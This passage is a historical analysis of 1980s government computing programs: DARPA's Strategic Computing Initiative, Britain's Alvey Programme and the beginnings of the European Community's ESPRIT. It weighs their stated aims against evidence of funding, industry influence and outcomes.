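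Cooper sent Kahn back to write a version with military applications. In May 1983 Kahn produced "Strategic Computing and Survivability", a ten-year plan in two phases. The Soviet Union had replaced Japan as its stated threat. "Survivability" referred to gallium arsenide chips, which withstand the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion better than silicon chips do. Kahn now promised a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an underwater vehicle that could steer itself. He called the plan an engineering development program, but he assigned only $130.5 million of the $689 million he wanted for the first phase, about 19 percent, to applications.

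The May draft contained two diagrams of the program. One was a pyramid that rose from chips through computer designs, AI and military applications to Kahn's broader goals of highly intelligent computers and a strong base of technology. The other was a time line leading to demonstrations. Roland and Shiman argue that the diagrams were incompatible, because in the pyramid research comes first and leads to applications, while in the time line the chosen application determines the research. The pyramid could appeal to researchers and the time line to Congress.

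Cooper was still dissatisfied. When Kahn went into the hospital for surgery in September 1983, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a computer scientist whom DARPA had just recruited from Xerox, to rewrite the plan. When Kahn returned, he found the new version "punchy" and "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the dated milestones on condition that neither his name nor Conway's appeared on the document. To get the dates, which made the plan look like a military schedule, he asked researchers, most of whom DARPA already funded, to predict where their own fields could be in five or ten years with enough money.

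The table compares the drafts, using the figures in Roland and Shiman's history.

| | September 1982 | May 1983 | October 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six years | Ten years, in two phases | Ten years |
| Cost | $648–730 million in all | $689 million for the first phase | About $600 million for the first phase |
| Research fields | Chips, supercomputers, AI | Chips, computer architecture, AI | Chips, computer architecture, AI |
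| AI topics | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Military applications | Possible examples only | Pilot's assistant, battle management, underwater vehicle | Pilot's assistant, battle management, land vehicle |

In the October version, Conway reversed the logic of the first draft, so that the applications were supposed to determine what the researchers worked on. The land vehicle, for example, was to cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, scout a target and report back. It would need computer vision to navigate, and DARPA estimated that it would also need an expert system applying 7,000 rules a second, when existing ones managed between 50 and 100.

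Five months earlier, DARPA had planned to build an unmanned submarine instead of a truck. If the Defense Department had needed the submarine badly enough to start a program for it, DARPA would hardly have made that change. The switch makes more sense as a way to win supporters. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, points out that the final list had something for each service, with a pilot's assistant for the Air Force, battle management for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army.

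The three research fields and the rough size of the request stayed the same across the drafts, while the stated enemy, the length of the program and the choice of vehicle changed. Kahn wrote the first two drafts, so their agreement mainly shows that he was consistent. The fields also survived Conway's rewrite, which is more telling because Cooper ordered it and Kahn had no part in it until the end.

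The small share for applications is weaker evidence than it looks. Kahn had scheduled most applications work for the second phase, and a sponsor that sincerely wanted a robot scout would have to pay first for the chips and software it needed. The same caution applies to the program's spending in 1984, when 14.7 percent of its $49.1 million went to applications and more than half went to chips and shared facilities for researchers. Roland and Shiman explain that work in those areas was already under way and could absorb money at once. But universities, the base of Kahn's research community, received 43 percent that year. The May plan, written to win over Congress, had given them only 25 to 30 percent.

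### Whether the applications were only a sales pitch

Peter Denning, a former president of the main American society of computer scientists, thought that DARPA's real purpose was to rebuild academic computing research. In his view, DARPA sold the research by appealing to fear of foreign competition, and won the Defense Department's support with visions of new defensive systems. This account fits Kahn well but Cooper less well, because Cooper kept fighting for the applications after Congress had approved the money.

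In 1984 Cooper moved the program out of Kahn's office and into his own. That November he set up a separate office for applications under Clinton Kelly, who managed the land vehicle. These changes suggest that Cooper saw applications as more than a sales pitch, though he may also have been trying to keep Kahn and Conway apart after their months-long struggle for control of the program. Cooper seems to have wanted military systems built by industry, while Kahn wanted a research base, and a single budget could support both aims as long as nobody had to choose between them.

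The armed services had a smaller part in the plan than its language suggested. Cooper and his superior, Richard DeLauer, had asked the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, to study military uses of the new computers. The board reported in December 1984, when the program was more than a year old. It endorsed DARPA's applications, but two members dissented. Robert Everett, who had helped build the country's air defense computers, thought the services mostly needed to understand their own problems better. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System 360, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved.

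### How Japan became the threat

In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, the book that McCarthy had reviewed skeptically. After visiting Japan, they argued that the Japanese were about to dominate AI, as they had other technologies invented in the United States. Feigenbaum told a House committee that June that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". He recommended DARPA, which he compared to MITI, as one of the institutions that could answer the challenge. Kahn's office had long funded him. In a revised edition published the same year, he and McCorduck singled out Strategic Computing as a particularly appropriate response.

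Many computer scientists called Feigenbaum "chicken little". Congress took him seriously, and Roland and Shiman attribute much of the alarm there to his book. Kahn had written his first proposal in September 1982, before the book came out, so it did not cause the program. Congress was also alarmed because Japanese companies had already taken much of the American market for cars and were doing the same in memory chips. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, brought up both industries when he complained to Cooper that the administration seemed indifferent to Japan. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start the program, and Battista told him to spend substantially more.

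Cooper and Kahn had both visited Japan, and they thought that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper also believed that the Fifth Generation project was mainly about machine translation. He used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", he told the historians, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for the argument. He said this in 1994, after MITI had closed the project with little to sell, when it was easy to claim that he had never been fooled. But Battista, a congressional staffer, had scolded him for indifference in 1983, which suggests that he was not truly alarmed then and had not yet learned to sound alarmed.

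Some of the alarm was sincere. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, feared that the Japanese would turn American research on parallel computers into products before American companies did. When he heard of the Japanese plan, he began calling company presidents and lobbying DARPA. His laboratory stood to gain from a larger program, as did nearly everyone qualified to judge the threat.

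Cooper, Kahn and Conway adjusted their argument to the audience. They told researchers first about facilities and the research base, and they told the Pentagon about weapons. Congress responded best to the argument about keeping ahead of Japan, although Cooper and Kahn believed it least and Kahn had removed Japan as the main threat from the May draft. President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983. Keeping ahead of Japan may well have been the actual goal of the members of Congress who voted for the funding, whatever DARPA then did with it.

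### The suspected link to missile defense

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced that he wanted a defense against ballistic missiles. The program soon became known as the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". Cooper told Congress about Strategic Computing about three weeks after Reagan's announcement, and says that he named both programs. Computer scientists who opposed automated weapons suspected that Strategic Computing was a place to hide part of the cost of the Strategic Defense Initiative.

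They had several reasons for their suspicion. A missile shield would need computers that could track thousands of objects and react within minutes, and DARPA's plan mentioned missile defense as a task that required automated systems. The government panel that studied the shield's feasibility devoted a volume of its report to computing. Cooper linked the two programs more than once in testimony. In 1984 DARPA handed its work on gallium arsenide chips, one of the original foundations of Strategic Computing, to the missile defense program.

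There is stronger evidence that Strategic Computing was not a disguised missile defense program. Kahn's first proposal, with the same three fields and a similar budget, came six months before Reagan's speech. Cooper and DeLauer both doubted that the shield could work. Cooper said its technologies were "not going to be successful in my lifetime", and he feared that they would take money from the rest of DARPA. He therefore moved the agency's missile defense research to a new organization, with funding that Roland and Shiman put at $300 million in one chapter and $400 million in another. If Cooper had meant to use Strategic Computing as cover for missile defense, he would have had good reason to keep the chips best suited to weapons in space.

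Later budget cuts support the same conclusion. After Congress passed a deficit-reduction law in 1985, Reagan protected the missile defense program, so the cuts fell more heavily on programs such as Strategic Computing. Stephen Squires, who managed its computer architecture work, then offered to consult for the missile defense office in return for some of the lost money. The two programs were linked by then, but apparently because a manager was looking for funds.

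Roland and Shiman found no evidence of the relationship that the critics feared. Their limited access matters most here, because they heard that money for secret programs passed in and out of the Strategic Computing budget, but nobody gave them documents. A former DARPA official estimated that the amounts going in and out were about equal, which suggests that the published total is roughly right but leaves open what the secret money paid for. The critics were right, however, that the research could be used in nuclear planning. From 1988 DARPA funded an experiment in revising the country's nuclear war plan in three days instead of the usual eighteen months. DARPA later brought this work into Strategic Computing, where it was the only project explicitly aimed at strategic war.

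### What became of the three applications

Kahn, Cooper and Conway all left DARPA in 1985, and their successors never agreed for long on how the parts of the program should fit together. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office, merged it with Cooper's applications office in 1986 and regrouped the projects under new headings. His successor, Jack Schwartz, thought it was futile to steer a whole field according to a plan, and he cut AI funding.

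Battle management did best. By the late 1980s the Navy was using two of the battle management expert systems extensively, one of which helped work out what forces a situation required. The Navy also adopted DARPA's way of building such software, starting from a rough prototype and improving it as officers used it.

The pilot's assistant project produced some useful components but ended well before anyone had the electronic copilot that DARPA had described. The land vehicle project also ended early, mainly because researchers could not find a reliable way to identify the road and its obstacles in camera images. Carnegie Mellon kept a related research vehicle, NavLab, running for years afterward. It was far more capable than any self-driving vehicle of 1983 but fell well short of what DARPA had promised.

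Expert systems had a similar problem. The planners wanted a general program that could be filled with the rules for any subject, on the model of a general-purpose computer. Researchers built good expert systems for particular jobs, but never combined the techniques in one general program. Speech recognition went better. By 1989 a system called Sphinx could recognize a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy and almost no delay, though not in the noise of a cockpit.

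The choices DARPA's managers made when the research went badly are better evidence of their aims than these mixed results. *ARPA and SCI*, Gwern's later review of the history, attributes the results to bottlenecks that may have been impossible to overcome at the time. DARPA would have failed to build the land vehicle in the 1980s whether its managers cared about the vehicle or only about the research money that came with it. The results therefore don't show that DARPA was insincere about the applications.

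### What DARPA kept

The clearest contrast with Japan is in special-purpose hardware. DARPA at first bought researchers the LISP machines they asked for, which were designed to run the main language of American AI, just as the field was turning to cheaper, general-purpose workstations. DARPA soon switched to workstations, while MITI's officials stayed with their special machines to the end. A sponsor that mainly wanted to equip researchers would be expected to switch, since Kahn's goal did not depend on which computer they used. But DARPA had also promised Congress capabilities rather than a particular machine, so it could switch without having to justify the change as MITI would have.

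DARPA also remained committed to MOSIS, a service Kahn had approved in 1979. University students and researchers sent their chip designs over the network and received finished chips to test within weeks. MOSIS did not fit DARPA's usual practice of starting risky projects and handing them on, and no company could make a business of it, but DARPA kept paying for it as a public good. Program manager Barry Leiner, however, turned down Strategic Computing money for research on computer networks because he already had enough and did not want the attention that a billion-dollar program would bring. Networking was central to Kahn's idea of a research base, but even he could not make his program managers follow the plan.

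Squires had the most success with parallel computers. He funded several competing designs, gave more money to those that worked, and got the finished machines to researchers. Thinking Machines and Intel did especially well out of this. In March 1991 Thinking Machines claimed the world speed record, at 5.2 billion arithmetic operations a second, and in May an Intel machine reached 8.6 billion. Programming such computers remained very difficult, and most AI problems did not divide neatly among thousands of processors. Roland and Shiman think that during the budget crisis of 1986 and 1987 Squires began to give up on matching the machines to AI, and that by 1991 he was pursuing speed for its own sake, with a target of a trillion operations a second.

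He also found a new justification for them. From 1987 a White House committee on research policy prepared a federal program in "high performance computing", for problems such as predicting the weather and designing drugs, and Squires helped to plan it. By 1990 DARPA had in effect moved its work on computers, chips and shared facilities from Strategic Computing into this program, which Congress established by law in December 1991. The machines continued to receive funding. DARPA reused the pyramid diagram, but machine intelligence was no longer at the top, much as Japan had disappeared from Kahn's second draft.

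The change went beyond the name and left AI behind. Kahn had wanted a base that included AI as well as faster computers. Barry Boehm, who became head of the computing office in 1989, restored much of the AI funding that Schwartz had cut. He had been skeptical of AI, but Feigenbaum and other leading researchers visited him and convinced him that the field's survival depended on DARPA. Of all the decisions made after Kahn left, restoring this funding best fits Kahn's wish to support researchers.

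Boehm also chose four small, well-defined applications, and one of them became the program's best-known success. The Dynamic Analysis and Reprogramming Tool, or DART, helped military planners decide how to load and route the ships and aircraft for a deployment. It cut to hours a job that had taken days or weeks, mostly by hand. In 1990 the Army used it to plan the move of a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf before the war with Iraq. Supporters have said that DART alone repaid everything the program spent on AI. Logistics was not among the program's three applications in 1983, but the Defense Science Board suggested it in 1984.

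In May 1993 congressional auditors criticized DARPA for overemphasizing hardware when software was too primitive to make parallel machines useful. They also confirmed that DARPA had made no major purchases of new machines from the rivals of Thinking Machines and Intel. DARPA removed Squires that August, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later.

Roland and Shiman concluded that Strategic Computing had been a source of funding for the research base rather than a coordinated effort to build machine intelligence. That is close to what Kahn had wanted, but it may also describe a program that had lost its purpose. Between 1985 and 1993 the managers changed its categories, its methods and finally its main goal, each for reasons that had little to do with the original plan. DARPA could have settled some of this by publishing a review when the program ended on 30 June 1993, but it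 did not, and Congress did not ask for one. In 1998, Roland learned how much the program had cost through a freedom of information request.

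## Britain's Alvey Programme, 1983 to 1990

Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won power in 1979 promising to intervene less in industry. Keith Joseph, her first industry secretary, had argued in 1978 that governments could not identify winning companies in advance, and that "winners do not need tax-payers money". In April 1983 the same government approved the Alvey Programme, which paid electronics companies, software houses and universities to do joint research in a few chosen technologies.

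Keliher's doctoral thesis, *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (1987), asks why a government that wanted to withdraw from markets put money into one of the country's fastest-growing industries, why believers in competition paid rivals to collaborate, and why opponents of picking winners picked technologies. Because officials had left almost no documents about many of the decisions, he interviewed about sixty people in 1986 and 1987, including eight of the twelve members of the committee that designed the program. He quotes most of them anonymously, and several had lost arguments inside the program, so the budgets and project lists in the thesis are better evidence than the interviewees' more colorful remarks.

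### A threatened cut and a mission to Tokyo

In September 1981, a month before MITI presented the Fifth Generation plan, Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council, which funded university research, planned to cut its spending on microelectronics by a quarter over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC, who chaired one of the council's committees, and David Thomas of its Rutherford Appleton Laboratory set out to stop the cut. They decided to propose a national program so large that the budget would have to rise. Thomas had suggested something similar earlier that year.

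The Department of Industry accepted MITI's invitation to the October conference and sent one of its officials, Reay Atkinson, with a banking researcher, a defense scientist and three professors. They came home convinced that the Japanese were serious. The whole team then joined a four-day workshop that Clarke chaired at Abingdon in January 1982. Few of the other participants came from companies. The participants proposed spending £250 million over five years, with a focus on "intelligent knowledge based systems", the British name for AI that reasons from stored knowledge. They wanted the state to pay the full cost of long-range research.

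Brian Oakley, then the research council's secretary, became the program's director and later wrote a memoir of it with the journalist Kenneth Owen. In a review titled *The Alvey Programme*, Ostler (1990) found their book useful for showing that the program was more than a panic reaction to the Tokyo conference. Oakley had an obvious reason to prefer that version, but Keliher's dates support it, since Clarke and Thomas were resisting the cut before the mission left. Like Kahn at DARPA, they already wanted the money, and Japan gave them an argument that ministers would listen to.

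### How the companies rewrote the plan

At the end of January 1982 the Department of Industry presented the proposal to company directors at a London hotel. Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, said he was delighted that no press were present, because industry needed to speak frankly about what the policy should be. According to Keliher, the leaders of Britain's main computer, chip and software companies had never before met as a group. They asked for a committee of inquiry. An official recalled that men from GEC and the defense electronics company Ferranti approached him at lunchtime to suggest John Alvey as its chairman. Alvey worked for British Telecom, but he had previously dealt with these companies as a customer while at the Ministry of Defence. One industrialist insisted there was nothing sinister in the choice, since they simply knew how he worked.

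The committee included officials and people from GEC, the electronics company Plessey, the computer maker ICL, the software house Logica and the chip maker Inmos. It had no academic member until it invited Roger Needham of Cambridge after its first meeting. Alvey wanted to begin with the market. In Oakley and Owen's book he recalls arguing for this for about an hour at the first meeting, then giving up and agreeing to talk about "enabling technologies". The committee chose four: very dense chips, software engineering (more systematic ways of writing programs), knowledge-based systems, and the "man-machine interface", which covered speech, images and displays. The industrialist who drafted the section on chips adapted a European proposal he already had.

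The committee's report, submitted in September 1982, said the program would improve Britain's competitive position in world markets for information technology. It contained no cost-benefit analysis and few checkable targets. It also changed the balance of the Abingdon plan, as Keliher's figures show.

| Field (£ million) | Abingdon workshop, January 1982 | Alvey report, September 1982 | Expenditure to June 1987 |
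|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and tools for designing them | 110 | 115 | 132 |
| Software engineering | 30 | 70 | 54 |
| Knowledge-based systems | 30 | 26 | 51 |
| Man-machine interface | 5 | 44 | 48 |
| Large demonstration projects | 30 | 58 | 43 |
| Communications, education, management and other | 45 | 39 | 5 |
| Total | 250 | 352 | 333 |

Academics and officials had put AI at the center of the plan, but a committee dominated by companies made it one of the smaller items and more than doubled the money for software. Keliher saw this as a bargain between the committee's software houses, which got the larger increase, and its chip makers, which kept the largest share.

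### Fifty or nothing

The committee wanted the state to pay 90 percent of the cost of industrial research whose results would be shared widely, and half the cost of the rest. That would have brought the state's share of industry's costs to about 60 percent, which the Treasury was ready to accept. One official remembered Thatcher saying "fifty or nothing". She and other ministers thought that a company paying only a tenth of the cost would not be careful with the money.

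Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, announced the program on 28 April 1983. The plan was for £350 million, of which the state would provide £200 million over five years. The Department of Industry's share was £110 million, the research council was to spend £50 million on university work, and the Ministry of Defence would add £40 million. Companies were to provide the other £150 million by matching what the state paid them. Keliher could not verify that they did, and his figures for industry's spending assume it. The £350 million is therefore a planned total and cannot be treated as a measure of what Britain spent.

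Thatcher's advisers could question the program's terms but not its technology. One of them told Keliher that they would not ask much about technical matters because they could not judge the answers. Nobody had offered them a rival plan, and the parts of the Alvey plan were so interdependent that they could only accept or reject it as a whole. A critic of the program described the Treasury's "Red Jelly Test", in which officials replaced the name of a technology with "red jelly" and checked whether the department's argument read just as well. If it did, the department had given no reason to favor that technology over any other. The Alvey proposal apparently passed, although the critic also wondered why GEC needed help when it had so much cash.

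The industry's commitment reassured the government. According to one industrialist, Thatcher telephoned Lord Weinstock, the head of GEC, to ask whether companies would lend staff to the program. The Confederation of British Industry, which usually opposed extra public spending, made an exception for Alvey. A former senior official explained that ministers did not object to an industry having a strategy, provided that they did not have to write it. This is a good answer to the third part of Keliher's puzzle, because leaving the choice of technologies to the companies let ministers fund the program without feeling that they had picked winners.

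Thatcher had less control over the details than it appeared. She wanted the program to have only a handful of staff, but Oakley persuaded each of the three sponsors to lend about ten people. One official told Keliher that Thatcher was not to know about this. Officials also enlarged the small steering committee she had insisted on.

### Who chose the program's aims

Keliher's explanation is industry capture, in which the organizations that a program pays come to choose its aims. He called the arrangement "meso-corporatism", meaning that the state and a single industry made and ran policy together. The industry had the technical knowledge and the government had the money, but the Alvey report had not given the program firm objectives, so companies and specialists supplied their own.

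Companies could influence the Alvey Programme because they also supplied its managers. Four of its first eight directors came on loan from GEC, ICL, Plessey and Logica. These directors helped write the research strategies and approve projects, and their own employers were sometimes among the applicants. Keliher did not suggest any impropriety, and the full board decided the contentious cases. He thought that Thatcher's rule requiring companies to pay 50 percent of the cost had also weakened the state's control, because companies would choose work they already wanted to do and the directorate could not easily push them toward anything else.

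The distribution of money supports him. His provisional figures put GEC's share at £18.8 million, Plessey's at £15.6 million, ICL's at £11.9 million and British Telecom's at £10.3 million. The top ten companies received about £83 million, more than half of the £150 million that the directorate had committed to 115 firms. Small software houses largely stayed out because few could afford to pay half the cost of a project.

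The chip projects look most like support for existing business. The directorate funded six complete manufacturing processes, all of which the companies already had in some form. One was a £7 million project at Ferranti for a process that its rivals considered obsolete. Ferranti had no partner, although the program existed to promote collaboration. Several people told Keliher that Ferranti got the money because it was Ferranti's turn. Someone senior in the program replied that Ferranti deserved support because it sold its chips to makers of power drills and toys, whereas GEC and Plessey were tied to the Ministry of Defence. In chips and software, about 40 percent of projects reported good commercial use within three years, which is fast for pre-competitive research and suggests that some of the work was already close to being a product when state funding began.

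Ostler quotes Bill Fawcett, the Ministry of Defence scientist who ran the chip program, as saying that if Alvey paid GEC and Plessey for things they would not do anyway, either Alvey or the companies had got something wrong. By this reasoning, the state had less reason to pay for a project the better it suited the company, and no selection procedure could remove that difficulty.

Keliher's claim that defense companies gained most holds up for chips but less well for the rest of the program. He estimated that half the work on chips was wholly or principally for defense, compared with a fifth of the work on software and a tenth of the work on AI. Based on his estimates and the spending in the table, about 28 percent of the program's money went to work wholly or principally for defense. That was a good return for the Ministry of Defence, which contributed £40 million of the planned £350 million,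 but most of the money went to other work. Defense companies might also have had better terms without Alvey. The ministry had been planning its own chip program, which would have paid their full costs, before it agreed to merge that program with Alvey.

Spending on AI is even harder to explain as capture by hardware companies, because it came to almost twice what the Alvey report had recommended, and university researchers dominated the group that planned the AI work. Instead, several groups seem to have each captured the part of the program they understood. The Ministry of Defence and its suppliers shaped the chip program, the larger software houses shaped software engineering, and academics shaped AI. Keliher's chapters support this reading better than his abstract, which mostly emphasizes large companies.

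Ostler's review suggests another possibility, that nobody was really directing the program. Oakley regretted putting too much money into chips and too little into the tools for designing them, and admitted that he had taken no account of industry's comments on the plan. He let board meetings ramble until a consensus emerged, which on some issues it never did. Ostler, who had worked in the directorate that succeeded Alvey, concluded that Oakley's decisions often "simply went by default". This account is compatible with capture, since other participants end up making the decisions that a director leaves open. But it implies that the government had hardly any strategy for the companies to defeat.

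Japan's computer makers had refused to pay for the Fifth Generation. The British companies in Alvey agreed to pay half, and got a program much closer to their existing plans. Their willingness to pay is evidence that the program served their aims.

### What the evaluators found

The National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, examined the program in a value-for-money report, *Department of Trade and Industry* (1988). The report came out in March, three months before the program was due to end and too early to judge how the research would affect sales.

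Guy, Georghiou, Ray and colleagues completed the official evaluation in 1991. Their main findings, which Ray later repeated, were that the program met research targets and built networks while the industry became less competitive. They also noted that important companies had passed wholly or partly into foreign ownership in the same years.

The evaluators' figures do not show that Alvey caused the decline or that it failed to lessen it. Ray described some of the program's obstacles. The directorate would not release money until partners had signed an agreement on who would own the results, and drafting these agreements delayed many projects by months. Some companies also had poor links between their research laboratories and their factories, so useful results stayed in the laboratory.

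Participants mentioned collaboration more often than any other success. Only three of Keliher's interviewees criticized it, and one senior industrialist thought that historians might remember Alvey mainly for bringing university and company laboratories together. The program's own ratings in 1986 were more mixed, with collaboration rated good or excellent in 62 percent of chip projects but only 42 percent of software projects. A Treasury official worried that companies which had learned to share research would go on to fix prices.

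### Why the government did not renew it

Ray describes Alvey as the first stage of a ten-year plan, of which the government funded only the first five years. The directorate committed 90 percent of its £200 million within 21 months, partly because officials feared that the Treasury would take back anything unspent. By early 1987 it had no money left to commit. Research already under way continued until about 1990.

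The industry wanted more, and in 1985 Geoffrey Pattie, Baker's successor as minister, invited companies to consider what should follow Alvey. Austin Bide, the head of the drug company Glaxo, led a committee of 26 that included people from banks and supermarkets as well as the electronics companies. It reported in November 1986. A year later, the government was still considering its recommendations, according to Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament.

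The successor program had less than £60 million for three years, under half of Alvey's annual rate, and tighter limits on what it could pay companies. Ostler reports that few companies took up the money. Ministers had signaled part of the reason early on, when the industry minister John Butcher said that the government would weigh any further support against proposals for European collaboration (Hansard, 1985). Much of the later British effort went into ESPRIT, the European Community's program.

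Timothy Walker, who directed the successor program, defended the decision by arguing that if Alvey had lowered the barriers to collaboration, companies no longer needed it, and if it had not, trying again would not help. He left out the possibility that Alvey had lowered the barriers partway, as the evaluation suggests. He also treated collaboration as the whole purpose of the program. Someone who still wanted to make the industry competitive would have asked whether five years of research had been enough.

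Walker's argument fits a government that had never meant to support the industry indefinitely, since an exception to free-market policy was easier to accept if it had an end date. During the first negotiations over Alvey's budget in 1982, the Treasury asked when the companies would be able to carry on alone. In April 1988, Butcher told the Commons that individual companies should decide how best to use information technology, although his department still supported some collaborative research (Hansard, 1988).

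The decision not to renew Alvey in its own form also limits Keliher's argument. He finished his thesis in November 1987, before the outcome was known. The companies had lobbied for a second program of similar size and had a committee's report to support them. If they had captured the government's policy as a whole, they should have got it. They had captured Alvey's research agenda, but the Treasury and ministers still controlled whether the program continued.

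The program is also hard to explain as an attempt by its sponsor, which became the Department of Trade and Industry in 1983, to preserve its own role. MITI had planned a successor before the Fifth Generation ended, but the British department let Alvey's money run out with nothing to replace it, and in August 1987 moved the directorate into its own offices. In *The Bureaucratic Imperative*, a study of Britain's part in ESPRIT, Ringrose (1994) argues that officials competing for budgets and responsibilities did shape policy, but only when ministers failed to set consistent objectives and keep control. Alvey's early years, when officials quietly exceeded Thatcher's staffing limit, fit this argument well. By 1987 ministers were paying closer attention, and the officials who wanted a second Alvey could not get one.

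## The European Community's ESPRIT program, from 1984

ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology, began in 1984 under the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. It was a larger joint research program than Britain's Alvey, and was already running when British ministers let Alvey lapse. The Commission, the Community's executive, proposed ESPRIT and ran it from Brussels. The Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, had to approve the money.

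The Alvey report had contained few checkable targets, but ESPRIT's planners named a market share and a date. Salén and Ballor (2026), in *Business Forums and Industrial Policy*, quote their aim of putting European companies "in a position of technological equality with their competitors" and winning about 30 percent of the world market within ten years. Europe accounted for about 30 percent of world demand, so the planners wanted European companies to sell as much information technology as Europeans bought. In the early 1980s, eight out of ten computers sold in Europe came from the United States, and nine out of ten video recorders from Japan.

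### Davignon and the twelve companies

The Commission had wanted a computing program since the mid-1970s. Germany and France attacked its first proposal because it would compete with their national programs, and the European Parliament complained that the Commission had not consulted the industry. After long delays the Council approved a much smaller version. Each large country preferred to support its own "national champions", the few companies it hoped could compete with IBM.

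*High-Tech Europe* (Sandholtz 1992) reports that Étienne Davignon, who became commissioner for industry in 1977, wanted to spare information technology the "tragedy" of European steel. He began by meeting the heads of the largest electronics companies in February 1980. By the end of 1981 he had formed a round table of twelve companies, including Siemens, Philips, Olivetti, Bull, GEC and ICL, which together earned about 70 percent of the European industry's revenue. The president of IBM Europe had suggested the American Business Roundtable as a model, but IBM was excluded because all twelve opposed its dominance. Davignon told them that if they wanted to cooperate, he would find the money.

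The companies then wrote most of the plan. They sent about a hundred engineers to technical panels, and at a one-day conference their executives went from room to room in pairs, looking for projects they could share. They also persuaded their own governments. The Commission had paid for several studies of the industry's needs, but according to Sandholtz these "had to vanish", because ministers would trust a plan more if it came from their own companies.

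Robb Wilmot, the head of ICL, told Commission officials he suspected that about half of the twelve only wanted the money and did not really intend to cooperate. They lobbied for larger shares and called small companies "poachers". Davignon insisted on choosing projects by technical merit. But the twelve had designed the 1983 pilot projects and were best prepared to bid for them, so they received about 70 percent of the pilot money.

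### Half the cost, two countries

ESPRIT paid half the cost of a project and the partners paid the rest, although universities and small companies could get more. Projects generally needed partners from at least two member countries. Outside experts judged the proposals without knowing who had written them. Commission staff then assessed the partners, and a committee of member governments gave final approval. The partners owned the results jointly, and teams on other ESPRIT projects could use them on favorable terms.

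All the research had to be pre-competitive. A speaker in the House of Lords explained that this meant research basic enough that commercial rivalry would not strain the team (Hansard, 1985). The legislation described it as five to ten years from the market. A Commission official defined it more loosely to Sandholtz as "anything two companies are willing to do together."

The label also solved a legal problem, because the Treaty of Rome, the Community's founding treaty, did not empower the Commission to run an industrial policy. Salén and Ballor argue that the label let the Commission present ESPRIT as a technology program instead of a transfer of industrial policy to Brussels. Davignon also kept the Commission's competition department, which might have objected, out of the planning. The choice of pre-competitive research is therefore poor evidence of how much the Commission cared about sales,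 because it would have had to use the same label even if it cared only about sales.

The Council approved the first phase on 28 February 1984, after the Commission had assured Germany and Britain that it would fit within existing research budgets. The plan was to spend 1.5 billion ECU over five years, with the Community providing half, but the money ran out in three. (The ECU was the Community's unit of account, which the euro later replaced at one to one.) By then ESPRIT had paid for 226 projects involving 420 organizations, in chips, software, advanced information processing (which included AI), office systems and factory automation. The twelve companies took part in 70 percent of the projects and received half the funding.

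### A sincere industrial program that fell short

In 1979 Davignon asked company heads what share of the world chip market Europe should aim for. In February 1983 a Commission official wrote an internal memo titled "ESPRIT: HOW MITI WOULD DO IT!", which recommended organizing joint research in Japanese ways and setting clear property rights to keep the results from foreign competitors. Both are good evidence that Davignon's team wanted stronger companies, since neither was meant to impress the Council. Commission officials would have had little reason to discuss competition with Japan among themselves if they had used it only as a sales argument.

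The budget was small for a program meant to win 30 percent of the world market. The Commission put it at 6 percent of what the European industry spent on research, when some American companies each spent $2 billion a year. The Commission chose that amount because it believed that European companies had neglected long-range research in their hurry to catch up. It calculated that ESPRIT would raise such research to the American and Japanese level, between 5 and 10 percent of total research spending. In *Technologies de l'information*, a French article from the pilot phase, Michel Carpentier, who ran the ESPRIT team, said that ESPRIT alone would not close the gap, but that without it Europe's chances of catching up were minimal.

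The gap did not close, and in 1986 the Commission cited forecasts that European producers' share of the world market would fall from 23 percent in 1980 to 21 percent in 1990. The forecasts were made before the first phase ended, so they can't measure what ESPRIT achieved, but the predicted trend was away from the target. The Commission used them to argue for a bigger second phase. A ministry protecting its budget would do that, but so would a sponsor that sincerely thought the first phase had been too small.

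A board of outside experts under A. E. Pannenborg, formerly of Philips, reviewed the completed first phase. About 60 percent of the participants who answered its survey thought ESPRIT had met its objectives well or adequately in factory automation and advanced information processing, but only about 40 percent thought so for chips, software and office systems. The board found the chip goals too ambitious for the money, and thought the early plans had missed the technologies at the core of the large companies' business. The projects' useful results included an international standard for office documents, and by the end of 1988 the projects had contributed directly to 42 products or services on the market.

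An earlier survey, for the 1985 review, raises doubts about how much ESPRIT changed. Seventy percent of respondents said they would have done the work anyway on a smaller scale, and 24 percent said they would not have done it. Thirty percent said that ESPRIT had accelerated their research, and 33 percent said that it had slowed them down. The political scientists John Peterson and Margaret Sharp, whom Salén and Ballor quote, thought the program had subsidized "lazy" national champions. They also blamed a European habit of expecting laboratory breakthroughs to make up for weak manufacturing and marketing. On this view, the Commission's stated objectives were its real ones, but it chose a poor way to achieve them.

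### A lasting role for the Commission

The other reading starts from what the program left behind. The table uses figures from Sandholtz and from Salén and Ballor.

| Measure | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| European producers' share of the world market | 23 percent (1980) | 21 percent (forecast for 1990) |
| New alliances between European and American companies | 32 (1983) | 49 (1986) |
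| New alliances among European companies | 6 (1983) | 46 (1986) |
| Community's framework program for research | 3.8 billion ECU (1983–1987) | 11.1 billion ECU (1994–1998) |

The alliance figures come from Jean-Marie Cadiou, who directed ESPRIT, and the companies were forming more alliances of every kind in those years. But executives in several countries told Sandholtz much the same thing. One British executive said ESPRIT's main success was a network that let him telephone friends at Siemens or Philips and ask what was going on. An executive at the French company Thomson was certain that contacts made in ESPRIT had led to the 1987 merger of its commercial chip business with Italy's SGS. Treleaven, of University College London, wrote that his university now had closer ties with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company.

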